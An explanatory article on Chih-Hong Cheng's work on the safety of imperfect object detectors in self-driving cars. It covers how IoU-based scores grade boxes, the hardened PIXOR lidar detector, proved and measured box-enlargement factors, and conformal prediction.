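# Chih-Hong Cheng's work on the safety of imperfect object detectors in driving

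## What an object detector gets wrong and when that is dangerous

A self-driving car plans its path around a list of nearby objects. The list comes from an object detector, a neural network that searches camera images or laser scans for vehicles, pedestrians and other road users. Some of the entries are wrong. Chih-Hong Cheng, a computer scientist at the University of Oldenburg in Germany, published papers between 2020 and 2026, most of them with colleagues, on keeping the car safe despite those errors.

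Cheng wrote *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (2020) alone at the car-parts supplier DENSO, redesigning a detector around a safety specification. Two papers on enlarging the detector's boxes came from Fraunhofer IKS, a research institute in Munich. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) proposed the enlargement, and *Unaligned but Safe* (2022) proved how much enlargement the worst case requires. Tobias Schuster and Emmanouil Seferis share first authorship of the 2022 paper, with Simon Burton and Cheng as co-authors.

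Brian Hsuan-Cheng Liao, of DENSO and the Technical University of Munich, leads the work on safety metrics and training losses, with Cheng, Hasan Esen and Alois Knoll. Their first preprint, *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2022), was developed into *USC* (2024), and *EC-IoU* (2024) uses a related idea. By then Cheng had moved to Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. The group's latest paper, *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026), lists Cheng at the University of Oldenburg. The university's *Chih-Hong Cheng* page lists Cheng as professor for Safety and Explainability of Learning Systems and still a visiting researcher at Chalmers.

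### One frame, from sensor to path

A lidar is a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Each scan produces a point cloud, a set of 3D points where pulses hit something, and the detector uses it to compute a list of boxes. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (Deniz and Koçyiğit, 2026) describes each box as having a position, a size, an orientation, a class label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Such a rectangle or cuboid is called a bounding box. The detector's output is the predicted box, and the correct box, which a human annotator draws or a simulator supplies, is the ground truth. Ground truth exists only for training and test data, so a car on the road can't check its predicted boxes against it.

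The raw output contains far too many boxes. In the lidar network that Cheng took as a starting point in 2020, each output cell covers 0.4 by 0.4 metres of ground and makes its own prediction, so neighbouring cells can produce several boxes for one car. Non-max suppression removes the duplicates. It discards every box whose confidence is below a threshold, keeps the most confident remaining box, deletes all boxes of the same class that overlap heavily with it, and repeats the process on the rest. In Cheng's example, two cells detect the same vehicle with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and non-max suppression keeps the first box and deletes the second. Because the score only estimates whether a vehicle is there, the kept box may fit the vehicle worse than the deleted one.

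The cleaned list usually passes through a tracker, which links boxes across frames, and a trajectory predictor, which estimates where each object is heading. Liao and colleagues point out in their 2022 preprint that a tracker may keep track of an object through a frame in which the detector missed it, and that a wrong motion estimate may cause a collision even when every box was on the safe side. They leave out both effects and judge the detector one frame at a time.

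The motion planner then chooses the car's path, treating the space outside the boxes as free. Many planners also keep a fixed margin, the planner buffer, around every box. Suppose the buffer is 30 centimetres. If the predicted box stops 20 centimetres short of a parked van's real corner, the path still clears the van. If it stops 50 centimetres short, the last 20 centimetres of the van lie in space that the planner counts as free, and no later step corrects the mistake. A wider buffer would absorb larger errors, but it would also close off gaps that the car could safely use. According to Liao and colleagues, separate companies often develop the detector and the planner for a mass-produced car, which also makes it hard to decide how large a buffer the detector's errors require.

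### Missed objects, false detections and badly fitting boxes

A detector outputs no box for an object it misses. Deniz and Koçyiğit note that the planner will therefore not brake for an undetected pedestrian.

A false detection is a box with nothing in it, and the car may brake or swerve for no reason. Cheng treats false detections as a performance problem and missed objects as a safety problem, but only when the car itself monitors the road. For driver assistance, such as automatic emergency braking, Cheng reverses this, because the human driver can still react to an object the system missed, whereas sudden braking for an object that isn't there risks a rear-end collision. The division is convenient for a first paper but incomplete, because a following driver can also run into a fully automated car that brakes for nothing. Cheng has since worked on false detections too, and the University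 of Oldenburg's *Publication* list includes a 2025 paper on reducing hallucinated detections.

A localisation error is a box that belongs to a real object but sits in the wrong place or is too small. Part of the object then sticks out into space that the planner treats as empty. Cheng's papers on driving safety deal mostly with localisation errors, and Schuster and colleagues explicitly limit their work to them. They assume that the detector has found the object and that the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least some known amount, then examine what effects the remaining mismatch can have.

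Whether an error counts as a missed object or a localisation error depends partly on how the test matches boxes to objects. If a pedestrian is half a metre wide and the predicted box is half a metre too far to the side, the predicted and true boxes share no area, and a test that requires overlap will record a miss. *nuScenes* (2019), which introduced a widely used driving dataset, gives this as one reason for matching boxes to objects by the distance between their centres instead.

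### How the usual scores grade a box

The standard measure of fit between two boxes is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (area that both boxes share) / (area that the two boxes cover together)

Intersection over union runs from 0, for boxes that do not overlap, to 1, for a perfect match. Non-max suppression uses the same ratio to decide which boxes overlap enough to be duplicates.

Mean average precision (mAP) is a single score for a whole detector. To compute it, an evaluator sorts all predicted boxes of one class by confidence and works down the list. At each point, precision is the share of boxes so far that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. The area under the curve of precision against recall is the average precision for that class, and mAP is the mean over all classes. The definition of a match varies. The older KITTI driving benchmark requires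 an IoU of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians. nuScenes requires the centres of the predicted and real objects to be within a set distance on the ground, and averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. Liao and colleagues cite surveys that found more than ten variants of the calculation, so an evaluator could choose one that makes a detector look better.

Matching by centre distance ignores the size of the box altogether, so the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) adds five errors measured on the matched boxes: in position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes (whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing, for example). The formula is

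NDS = 1/10 × [5 × mAP + sum over the five errors of (1 − min(1, error))]

so that mAP supplies half of the score. Two detectors from *nuScenes* show what the second half adds. PointPillars, which uses lidar, and MonoDIS, which uses camera images, have nearly the same mAP, 30.5% and 30.4%. PointPillars misplaces its matched boxes by 0.52 metres on average against 0.74, and its velocity error is 0.32 metres per second against 1.55. Its NDS is 45.3%, and that of MonoDIS is 38.4%.

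### Why a higher IoU need not be safer

One detector might draw an 8 by 10 box wholly inside an object that measures 10 by 10. The shared area is 80 and the combined area is 100, so the IoU is 0.80, and a fifth of the object lies outside the box. Another detector might draw a 15 by 15 box around the whole object. The shared area is then 100 and the combined area is 225, so the IoU is 0.44. A planner could hit the object while staying out of the smaller box, but not while staying out of the larger one.

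Scores built on IoU have the same problem. With a matching limit of 0.5, the 8 by 10 box counts as a correct detection, while the 15 by 15 box counts as a false detection and the object inside it as missed. The size error in NDS also favors the smaller box. It is 1 minus the IoU of the predicted and true boxes after the evaluator aligns them. If both predicted boxes have the right height, the one that leaves part of the object uncovered gets an error of 0.20, and the one that covers it gets 0.56.

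Measurements on real detectors are consistent with this. *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations* (2022) reports how mAP changes when one corner of every box moves by one pixel. Enlarging and shrinking the boxes lowered mAP by similar amounts, about 4% for a model's predictions and about 10% for exact copies of the ground truth. For a planner without a buffer, however, the two changes have opposite effects on safety, because a shrunken box can leave part of the object outside it.

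The danger also depends on which side of the object the predicted box leaves uncovered. In *EC-IoU*, Liao and colleagues illustrate this with a pedestrian, a truck and a car, each with alternative predicted boxes whose IoU is roughly 0.7. Some of the boxes cover the side facing the self-driving car and others don't, and only that side is in immediate danger of a collision. The group's 2026 paper has a starker example, in which two predictions for a truck ahead have the same IoU and the same position error, but one places the truck too far away. Position error measures the distance between centres and ignores direction, so an error away from the car counts the same as an equal error towards it.

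This matters because even leading detectors draw imperfect boxes. Liao and colleagues cite findings that the IoUs of these boxes tend to level off between about 0.7 and 1. At an IoU of 0.7, a box can still leave 30% of the object uncovered.

### Containment, and the demands of ISO 21448

Cheng and colleagues replace the graded score with a yes-or-no test. In their 2021 definition, a pedestrian detection is safe if the predicted box contains the whole ground-truth box. The 15 by 15 box passes this test and the 8 by 10 box fails.

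The test assumes that the planner never lets the car enter a predicted box. No buffer is then necessary, because the car cannot hit an object that lies entirely inside its box. If the planner sometimes cuts across the edge of a box, containment doesn't guarantee that the car will miss the object. The test is stricter than necessary when the planner reliably keeps a buffer, since the buffer already protects objects that stick out slightly from their boxes.

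Containment has two other limits. First, a box that fills the entire image contains every pedestrian in it, but a car relying on such boxes would never move, so developers still need an accuracy score alongside the safety test. Second, the 2021 paper uses two-dimensional boxes, which give an object's position in the camera image but not its distance, so the later USC metric adds a condition on distance.

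A criterion of this kind suits the way in which the car industry regulates itself. ISO 21448 is the international standard for hazards that arise although no part of the vehicle has broken down, a field known as the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. ISO (2022) defines a performance insufficiency as a technical limitation that contributes to hazardous behaviour once certain conditions trigger it, and the standard guides developers through identifying such limitations, evaluating their effects, modifying the function where necessary and assessing the risk that remains. (A second edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* reached the working-draft stage in July 2026.)

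Making the detector more accurate is a poor answer to that demand. Cheng and colleagues observe that a developer who argues for safety from mAP alone would need a perfect mAP, and they put the best detector of 2021 at 78.5% on COCO, a widely used collection of everyday images. Any score below 100% leaves some errors, and mAP does not show whether they resemble the 8 by 10 box or the 15 by 15 one. Cheng and colleagues also consider the standard a high-level method, under which developers must work out what evidence would count. They propose taking one known limitation, a box that fails to cover the pedestrian, and building a countermeasure specifically for it.

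## Building safety requirements into a lidar detector

The year before, Cheng had tried a more ambitious approach than correcting one known limitation of a finished detector. The 2020 paper on hardening 3D detectors starts with a written statement of what the detector must get right and where, then changes the network's output layers, training loss and post-processing to meet it.

### The specification

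The specification defines a critical area, a rectangle on the ground that begins at the car and extends a chosen distance forward and to each side. The detector must not miss any object in this area, and an object counts as detected only if the predicted box is within a fixed tolerance of the ground truth. Cheng asks for reasonable accuracy outside the area but sets no hard limit, because missing an object there creates no immediate danger of a collision.

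The tolerance depends on how large an error the planner's buffer can absorb. The developer chooses the size of the critical area and has to consider the planner's abilities, the quality of the labels and how hard the car can brake. Safety takes priority over accuracy within this area, so Cheng rules out a network that draws tighter boxes but may miss an object there.

The requirement applies only where an object exists, so a false detection cannot violate it. Cheng applies this rule only to cars at level 3 or above on the SAE scale of driving automation, where the system does not rely on a supervising driver. Driver assistance, where the priorities are reversed, is level 2.

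A fixed rectangle is a crude measure of danger because it ignores how objects move. If it extends 30 metres ahead, a parked car at 25 metres counts as critical, but a motorcycle speeding towards the detector's own vehicle from 35 metres does not. *USC* calls the 2020 framework "conceptual" and credits Lyssenko and colleagues with refining the idea by taking the motion of objects into account.

### PIXOR with two heads

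Cheng applied the specification to PIXOR, a fast lidar detector that Yang, Luo and Urtasun (2019) designed to locate vehicles. Its input is a map of the point cloud seen from above. Each pixel covers 10 by 10 centimetres, and a stack of 35 height slices records where the laser hit something. A large network, the backbone, converts this map into features, which are numbers that summarise local patterns. A small network, the header, converts the features into predictions.

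The output is a coarser grid of 40-centimetre cells, with seven numbers per cell. One is the confidence that the cell belongs to a vehicle. The other six describe the vehicle's box: the cosine and sine of its heading, the distances from the cell to the box's centre along two axes, and the logarithms of its width and length. The box has no height because PIXOR treats all vehicles as being on the same ground. A typical car covers about 45 cells, and Yang and colleagues train the network to detect the car at each of them except those near its edge, which is why one car produces so many boxes.

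Cheng first trains PIXOR in the usual way and then freezes the backbone's weights. Two heads share the backbone's features. The head for the non-critical area is the original head without the outputs for critical cells, and it receives no further training. The head for the critical area starts from the same weights, keeps only the outputs for critical cells, and is trained again with a new loss.

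This arrangement leaves the network's predictions outside the critical area unchanged. It also limits what the second round can achieve, since the critical head has to use features from ordinary training. No head can make up for missing data, either. Yang and colleagues report that PIXOR generally fails when the lidar has recorded no points on an object.

### A loss that reaches zero

A loss is the number that training is meant to reduce. PIXOR's original loss for the six box outputs is zero only when every output equals its label, which almost never happens. Cheng replaces it with one that is zero whenever the outputs are within the tolerance.

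The idea comes from an earlier network that outputs a single position, the centre of the car's lane in a camera image. Cheng (2019), in *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving*, reports that two attempts to label the same 1,280-pixel-wide image commonly differed by 10 pixels. Training a network to match such a label to the pixel makes little sense. A tolerance can also come from the quality contract between a car maker and its supplier.

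The loss measures how far a value v lies outside an interval:

dist(v, low, up) = max(low − v, v − up, 0)

This is the version in the 2020 paper's table of PyTorch code. The definition in the paper's text is different and must be a mistake, because it takes the smaller of the distances to the two ends of the interval. It would therefore penalise a perfect prediction and reward one at the edge of the tolerance.

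For a cell with a vehicle, where t is the confidence threshold and each box output has its own tolerance δ, the loss is

loss = dist(confidence, t, ∞) + sum over the six box outputs of dist(output, label − δ, label + δ)

For an empty cell it is

loss = dist(confidence, −∞, t)

Suppose t is 0.5 and a cell inside a car has a confidence of 0.45. That adds 0.05 to the loss. If the car's centre lies 1.00 metre from the cell along one axis, the prediction is 1.25 and the tolerance is 0.10, the error exceeds the tolerance by 0.15. With the other five outputs within tolerance, the total is 0.20. Once the confidence reaches 0.5, raising it to 0.9 brings no further reduction, because post-processing only checks whether it passes the threshold. (The printed formula adds the box terms to empty cells as well. The accompanying text does not, and an empty cell has no correct box to compare with.)

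The loss for empty cells still discourages false detections in the critical area during training. The six box outputs enter the training loss separately, whereas the group's later losses compare whole boxes by their overlap.

### From tolerance to margin

Zero loss limits the error in each of the six numbers, but a planner needs a bound on how far the real car can extend beyond its predicted box. The paper's Lemma 1 converts the tolerances into a margin. Enlarging the box by this margin guarantees that it contains the car.

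Let l and w be the predicted length and width. The network predicts logarithms, so a tolerance on them becomes a factor on the sizes, and the real car can be at most L = l × 10^δ long and W = w × 10^δ wide. Let φ be the angle between the predicted and the real car. The margins must then exceed

length: √(δx² + δy²) + max over φ of ½ (L cos φ + W sin φ − l)

width: √(δx² + δy²) + max over φ of ½ (W cos φ + L sin φ − w)

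The square root is the largest shift of the centre, given tolerances δx and δy on its two coordinates. The rest of the formula covers size and rotation. A rectangle of L by W rotated by φ fits into an upright rectangle of length L cos φ + W sin φ and width W cos φ + L sin φ, and the formula takes half the difference between that rectangle and the predicted one. Because the difference is halved, the margin has to go on each side of the box, although the lemma's wording could suggest adding it once to the whole width.

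The largest φ follows from the tolerances on the sine and cosine. If each may be off by 0.1, Cheng sets it at 10 degrees. This is slightly cautious, because a turn of just over 8 degrees already breaks one of the tolerances.

The paper doesn't include a worked example, so this illustration is calculated from its formulas. It assumes a predicted car of 4.5 by 1.8 metres, a position tolerance of 0.1 metres on each axis, a tolerance of 0.01 on the logarithms and up to 10 degrees of rotation.

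| | Length | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted size | 4.50 m | 1.80 m |
| Largest real size (× 1.023) | 4.60 m | 1.84 m |
| Upright rectangle around it at 10 degrees | 4.85 m | 2.61 m |
| Margin per side for size and rotation | 0.18 m | 0.41 m |
| Margin per side for position | 0.14 m | 0.14 m |
| Total margin per side | 0.32 m | 0.55 m |
| Enlarged box | 5.14 m | 2.90 m |

The box widens by more than a metre, mostly because of rotation. Turning a long car even slightly moves its corners far to the side. If rotation were limited to 3 degrees, the width margin would fall to 0.28 metres. A developer who wants smaller boxes should therefore improve the heading estimate before the position estimate.

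The margin depends on the predicted size, so it differs from car to car. Cheng also gives a constant margin, which assumes that no predicted vehicle is longer than 6 metres or wider than 2.5 metres. The system must then check for predictions that exceed these limits while the car is driving. With the tolerances from the example, the constant margin would be 0.39 metres at each end of the vehicle and 0.68 metres on each side. A planner that already keeps a buffer of that size would not need the enlargement.

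### Merging boxes instead of deleting them

Ordinary post-processing can undo the guarantee. Suppose one cell has zero loss, so its enlarged box contains the whole car. If a neighbouring cell predicts a worse box for the same car but with higher confidence, non-max suppression deletes the box guaranteed to contain the car.

For this to happen, the neighbour's own loss must be above zero, or it must be one of the edge cells that PIXOR's training ignores. If every cell on the car had zero loss, any surviving box would carry the same guarantee. But on the road nobody can tell which boxes are good, so Cheng keeps all of them. The replacement, non-max-inclusion, works in five steps:

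1. Sort the boxes by confidence and discard those below t.
2. Take the most confident box off the list and start a group with it.
3. Move every remaining box that overlaps heavily with it into the group.
4. Draw one box that contains the whole group and output it.
5. Return to step 2 until the list is empty.

Non-max-inclusion never discards a box above the threshold, so if one enlarged box in the group contains the car, the merged box does too. It runs only in the critical area, and non-max suppression still handles the rest.

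The method's weakness is that a single bad box above the threshold enlarges the result for the whole group. The method also can't help with an object that no cell detects with enough confidence.

### Training on ranges

This guarantee covers only the individual scans in the training data. Even with zero loss on one scan, the detector can still make a large error on a nearly identical one, a known problem with neural networks. Cheng therefore proposes a second way to train the critical head, using ranges of values instead of single values.

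The 2019 paper starts the ranges at the features, partway through the network, for two reasons. Tracking possible errors from the raw input through every layer scales badly and produces imprecise results, and a small change in the features can represent a change that affects the whole input. During training, each feature x becomes a range from x − ξ to x + ξ, where ξ is the perturbation bound. The network then computes the lowest and highest value each later neuron could produce.

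A neuron that computes 2a − 3b outputs −1 when a and b both equal 1. If ξ is 0.1, each input can range from 0.9 to 1.1, so the lowest possible output is 2 × 0.9 − 3 × 1.1 = −1.5 and the highest is 2 × 1.1 − 3 × 0.9 = −0.5. Over many layers, such ranges become wider than necessary because they allow every feature to take its worst value at once, but they always contain the real output.

Cheng's robust loss applies the tolerance to these ranges. In a cell with a vehicle, even the lowest possible confidence must reach t, and in an empty cell, even the highest must stay at or below t. For each box output, the loss is the average of dist at the two ends of the range. In an example from Cheng's 2019 paper, the output range is −2 to 5.5 and the tolerance interval is −1 to 4. The ends of the range fall outside the interval by 1 and 1.5, so the loss is 1.25. When the detector runs on the road, ξ is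 0, so the ranges shrink to single values and the head works like an ordinary one.

Lemma 2 applies to any scan whose features all lie within ξ of a training scan's features. If a cell has zero robust loss on the training scan, then on the new scan the detector's confidence in that cell will be on the correct side of t, and for a vehicle all six box outputs will lie within tolerance of the label. This holds regardless of how the new scan came about.

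However, this label belongs to the training scan. If a new scan had nearly the same features but the real car stood half a metre further left, the lemma would guarantee a box near the old, labelled position.

Nor can anybody tell from ξ which physical changes, such as rain or a roof box on a car, would keep the features close enough for the lemma to apply. The condition is also hard to meet, because every feature in the critical area has to stay within ξ. PIXOR's header has 96 features per cell, so a critical area of 75 by 75 cells has 540,000. For scans outside this range, which may be nearly all scans on the road, the developer has to rely on ordinary testing.

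### What Cheng measured

Cheng ran two initial tests on the KITTI driving dataset. One measured how much non-max-inclusion enlarges the boxes. A single vehicle could have up to 20 boxes to merge, and containing them all could require a box 60% wider and 30% longer than the most confident one.

Part of that growth comes from the prototype, which Cheng calls "admittedly non-optimal". It repeatedly multiplies the box's length by 1.05 and its width by 1.1 until everything fits. Five rounds increase the length by 28% and the width by 61%, close to the reported figures. Because both dimensions grow together, the box can become much too wide before it covers the last few centimetres of length. Fitting each side separately would give a smaller box.

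For the other test, of robust training, Cheng used unofficial code for PIXOR. Huang and Liu describe it in *Bird's Eye View Object Detection Algorithm for self-driving Cars* as an ongoing attempt to implement the detector for the University of Toronto's self-driving team. The critical area reached 30 metres ahead and 15 metres to each side, small enough for training on one graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory. The perturbation bound was 0.001, the confidence threshold 0.5 and the tolerance 0.01 for all six box outputs. With these settings, some networks had a robust loss of zero after ordinary training alone.

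Cheng concludes that the networks inherently tolerate very small perturbations and notes that a developer could raise ξ to require more tolerance. But the paper reports no results for a network trained that way, so the test doesn't show that robust training improves anything.

A robust loss of zero from the published code doesn't strictly satisfy the condition of Lemma 2. The code computes proper ranges for two layers, but for the last one it feeds in all the lower values and then all the upper values. For the neuron 2a − 3b, this gives −0.9 and −1.1, when the true range is −1.5 to −0.5. The tolerance of 0.01 may also not mean one centimetre. Yang and colleagues rescale all six box outputs to the same spread before training, and if the code does the same, 0.01 is a hundredth of a standard deviation.

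At 100 kilometres per hour, a car covers 30 metres in just over a second, so motorway driving would need a much longer critical area. PIXOR's precision drops quickly with distance. On KITTI, with a required IoU of 0.7, Yang and colleagues measured an average precision of 87.7% for cars within 30 metres, 60.1% between 30 and 50 metres, and 21.6% between 50 and 70 metres. Zero loss would therefore be hardest to reach in the distant cells that a longer area adds.

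Cheng did not measure whether the hardened detector misses fewer objects on new data, or how a car drives with the larger boxes. The effect on driving could be large. If merging makes a 1.8-metre-wide car's box 60% wider than the car and the margin from the example above adds another 0.55 metres per side, the final box is about 4 metres wide. Around a car in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, it would extend about 0.25 metres into the lane on each side. A planner that keeps its vehicle out of every box would then have to steer around a car that is staying in its own lane.

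## Enlarging predicted boxes so that they cover the object

The 2021 countermeasure is a post-processor that enlarges every predicted box after non-max suppression and before the motion planner, without changing the trained network. The two Fraunhofer papers differ in how the developer chooses the enlargement factor.

### A factor measured on training images

In Cheng and colleagues' method, the developer chooses the factor by running the finished detector on all training images and recording, for every box that fails to cover its pedestrian label, how much wider and taller it would have to be. In the paper's illustration, one box must be 1.9 times as wide, another must be 1.8 times as wide and 1.2 times as tall, and a third already covers its pedestrian. The post-processor stores the two maxima, 1.9 and 1.2, and applies them to every box while the car is driving. This multiplies the area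 of every box by 2.28, including boxes that were already large enough.

Memorising the maximum is the simplest version. Cheng and colleagues also want the factor to allow for variation in the training data, but they don't explain how to calculate that allowance.

### The machine-checked safety argument

The goal, G1, is that the enlarged box covers the pedestrian everywhere in the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the car is meant to drive. Cheng and colleagues first drew the argument for G1 as a diagram with two premises, E1 and E2. They then translated it into logical formulas and tried to derive G1 in PVS, a program that checks proofs. The derivation failed until they added E3 and E4:

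- **E1:** The training data faithfully represent the operational design domain. Whatever holds for the detector on every training image also holds on the road.
- **E2:** On every training image, the enlarged box covers the label.
- **E3:** On every training image, the label covers the pedestrian.
- **E4:** If A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

The main omission was E3. E2 is about labels and G1 is about pedestrians, so if an annotator's label leaves out an outstretched arm, a box can cover the label without covering the arm. E4 is obvious to a human reader, but it must be an explicit rule in PVS. Together, E2, E3 and E4 imply that the enlarged box covers the pedestrian in every training image, and E1 extends this to the road.

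PVS checks only the deduction, not the premises. Cheng and colleagues admit that E1 is "extremely strong" and use it to keep the example simple. Taken literally, E1 is almost impossible to satisfy, because it applies to every property and to every function that assigns a box to an image. One such function assigns box A to all training images and a different box B to all other images. The property "the assigned box is A" then holds for every training image, so by E1 it holds for every image on the road. That is possible only if every image on the road is already in the training set.

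The PVS code also gives the detector exactly one box per image, so it cannot represent a pedestrian whom the detector misses.

The exercise still exposed a hidden assumption, and Cheng and colleagues draw two lessons from it. One is that Cheng's 2020 paper connected non-max-inclusion with the goal of not missing objects but never logically derived that it serves this goal, which they call a common weakness in the field.

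Some safety engineers assign a degree of confidence to each premise and combine these with Dempster–Shafer theory, a set of rules for pooling evidence. With full confidence in E1 and E2, an engineer could calculate full confidence in G1, even though G1 does not follow without E3. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat the calculated confidence as an upper bound at best.

### A factor proved from the IoU bound

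Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Formally Compensating Performance Limitations for Imprecise 2D Object Detection*, the published version of *Unaligned but Safe*, replaced the measured maximum with a proved one. They assume that every predicted box has an IoU of at least α with its object. The theorem states that the enlargement factor

k = (2 − α) / α

is then always enough to cover the object, and that no smaller factor is enough in every case.

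The worst case is a box that falls short on one side only. Suppose an object is 10 units wide, and the predicted box has the correct height but covers only the left half of the object. The IoU is 0.5. The centre of the box is 2.5 units from the object's left edge and 7.5 from its right edge, so the half-width must grow from 2.5 to 7.5, which makes k = 3. Because the centre stays fixed, the box also extends 5 units past the object's left edge. Its already correct height triples too, because the post-processor has no information about which side falls short. The area of the box grows ninefold, to 4.5 times that of the object.

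The proof that nothing can be worse starts with the region that the predicted box and the object share:

1. The combined area in the IoU formula is at least as large as the object. The shared area is therefore at least α times the object's area.
2. The shared region is a rectangle inside the object. If the object is p times as wide and q times as tall as this region, then p × q is at most 1/α. Neither p nor q can be below 1, so neither can exceed 1/α.
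3. Let x be the width of the shared region. The object is at most x/α wide. The region needs the most enlargement when it touches one side of the object, and its half-width must then grow from x/2 by up to x/α − x. That is a factor of 1 + 2(1/α − 1), which equals (2 − α)/α. The same holds for height.
4. The predicted box contains the shared region. When both grow by the same factor around their own centres, the sides of the larger rectangle move outwards at least as far, so it still contains the smaller one. The enlarged predicted box therefore covers the object too.

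The proof is short because its last step doesn't depend on where the rest of the predicted box lies. But IoU is also lower when a box is too large, and the formula doesn't distinguish these boxes from ones that are too small. The 15 by 15 box described earlier needs no enlargement, although its IoU is only 0.44. A developer who lowered α to 0.44 to include such boxes would have to set k at 3.5, which would make this box 52.5 units wide.

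The formula also works in reverse. For a given k, the lowest IoU at which coverage is certain is

IoU = 2 / (1 + k)

If the developer can accept enlarging boxes by a factor of 1.5, every box with an IoU of at least 0.8 will cover its object afterwards. The ordinary IoU score can therefore help assess safety, because the developer can count the boxes in labelled test data that reach 0.8 and know that all of them will pass the containment test once enlarged.

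### Sharing the work with the planner buffer

If the planner already keeps a buffer, part of the enlargement is unnecessary. A buffer of X metres on each side of a box that is W metres wide has the same effect as adding 2X/W to the factor. The post-processor then needs only

remaining factor = max(k − 2X/W, 1)

where W is the width of the widest object of that type. The widest object sets the limit because the buffer is a fixed distance and the enlargement is a proportion. With a buffer of 0.5 metres, a car that appears 1.8 metres wide from behind would allow a reduction of 0.56. According to Schuster and colleagues, German law permits cars up to 2.5 metres wide and 7 metres long. Such a car can appear as wide as its diagonal, 7.43 metres, and then the reduction is only 0.13. At an IoU bound of 0.5, the factor for all cars therefore falls from 3 to just 2.87. For pedestrians no wider than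 1 metre, the same buffer would reduce it to 2.

A buffer can fully replace the enlargement only if the predicted boxes are already accurate. At an IoU bound of 0.9, k is 1.222, and a buffer of about 0.83 metres is enough (the paper gives 0.82). At a bound of 0.5, the buffer would have to be 7.43 metres on each side of every car.

### Proved and measured factors compared

To see how far real errors fall short of the worst case, Schuster and colleagues trained YOLOv5s, a small and fast image detector, on pictures from the CARLA driving simulator. The dataset has 820 training images and 208 test images. For every IoU bound from 0.1 to 0.9, they measured how much the predicted boxes for cars had to widen. Four of the nine bounds show the pattern:

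| IoU bound (α) | Proved factor | Largest measured factor | Mean measured factor | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.0 | 4.40 | 1.083 | 0.176 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.261 | 1.075 | 0.118 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.444 | 1.044 | 0.058 |
| 0.9 | 1.222 | 1.128 | 1.023 | 0.030 |

A typical box needs to widen by only a few percent, but a few boxes need to more than double in width. The largest measured factor can depend on very little data. It is 2.36 at IoU bounds of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, but 4.40 at a bound of 0.1. The higher value comes from boxes with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.2, perhaps from only one of them, and a dataset without such boxes would have produced a factor about half as large.

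The paper also reports that the gap between the proved factor and the largest measured factor is more than three standard deviations at every bound below 0.8. This matches the table, but the paper wrongly treats 0.9 as an exception, like 0.8. The gap is about one standard deviation at 0.8 and 3.1 at 0.9.

Another possible rule is to use the mean plus six standard deviations, but this isn't cautious enough here, because the largest measured factor exceeds it at every bound up to 0.8. At 0.5, for example, the rule gives 1.780, but at least one car in the training data needed 2.261. Most values lie close to 1 and a few lie far above it, so the standard deviation describes the dangerous cases poorly. Schuster and colleagues note that, without further assumptions about the distribution, the rule only limits failures to 2.78%, or one box in 36.

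All these measurements come from the training images. The paper doesn't report how often the largest measured factor fails on the 208 test images, which would have directly tested premise E1.

### What the proved factor depends on

Schuster and colleagues contrast their factor with the measured one, whose guarantee depends on new data resembling the training data. Their geometry doesn't depend on data, but the minimum IoU does, and the car cannot check it while driving. If the developer assumes a minimum IoU of 0.5 and the IoU drops to 0.4 in heavy snow, the post-processor still applies a factor of 3, when covering the object can take a factor of 4. The developer therefore still needs an assumption about new data, although a minimum IoU is a far weaker assumption than E1.

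The theorem does not cover missed objects. As α approaches 0, k grows without limit, and if there is no predicted box, there is nothing to enlarge. The proof also requires two-dimensional boxes with horizontal and vertical sides, but boxes on a map of the ground can be rotated relative to each other, and their overlap is then usually not a rectangle.

With k = 3, the box around a 1.8-metre-wide car becomes 5.4 metres wide and extends almost a metre beyond each side of a 3.5-metre lane. At an IoU bound of 0.9, it would be 2.2 metres wide. The guarantee is therefore practical only for a detector that already draws very good boxes. Neither paper tests how a car drives with the enlarged boxes.

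### Conformal prediction

A developer who can't justify a worst-case bound can aim for a known error rate instead. *Object Detection with Probabilistic Guarantees* (De Grancey, Adam and colleagues, 2022), which cites both Fraunhofer papers, applies conformal prediction to pedestrian boxes. This statistical method needs a calibration set of labelled examples that the detector has not trained on. The developer records the smallest margin that would make each predicted box cover its object, then chooses a margin large enough for most of the examples.

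Suppose there are 99 calibration pedestrians and the acceptable error rate is 10%. The developer counts the next, unseen pedestrian as a failure in advance, so at most 9 of the 99 may stay uncovered, and therefore takes the 90th smallest margin. The enlarged box then has at most a 10% probability of failing to cover a new pedestrian. This holds for any detector, however bad, as long as the calibration and new examples are exchangeable, which roughly means they come from the same source in random order.

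Conformal prediction can also use enlargement factors. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a robot controller that represents obstacles as ellipsoids. For each calibration scene, the method finds the smallest factor that makes the predicted ellipsoid cover all of the obstacle's true points.

The maximum that Cheng and colleagues memorised is close to the strictest conformal factor. If they had taken a single maximum factor from 999 calibration pedestrians instead of from training images, the probability of failure on a new pedestrian would be at most 1 in 1,000. By the same calculation, an error rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 calibration examples.

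Cheng and two of the 2022 co-authors soon adopted the method. *Statistical Guarantees for Safe 2D Object Detection Post-processing* (Seferis, Burton and colleagues, 2023) extends it to wrong classes, missed objects and video, and examines what happens as the acceptable error rate falls toward the levels that high safety requires.

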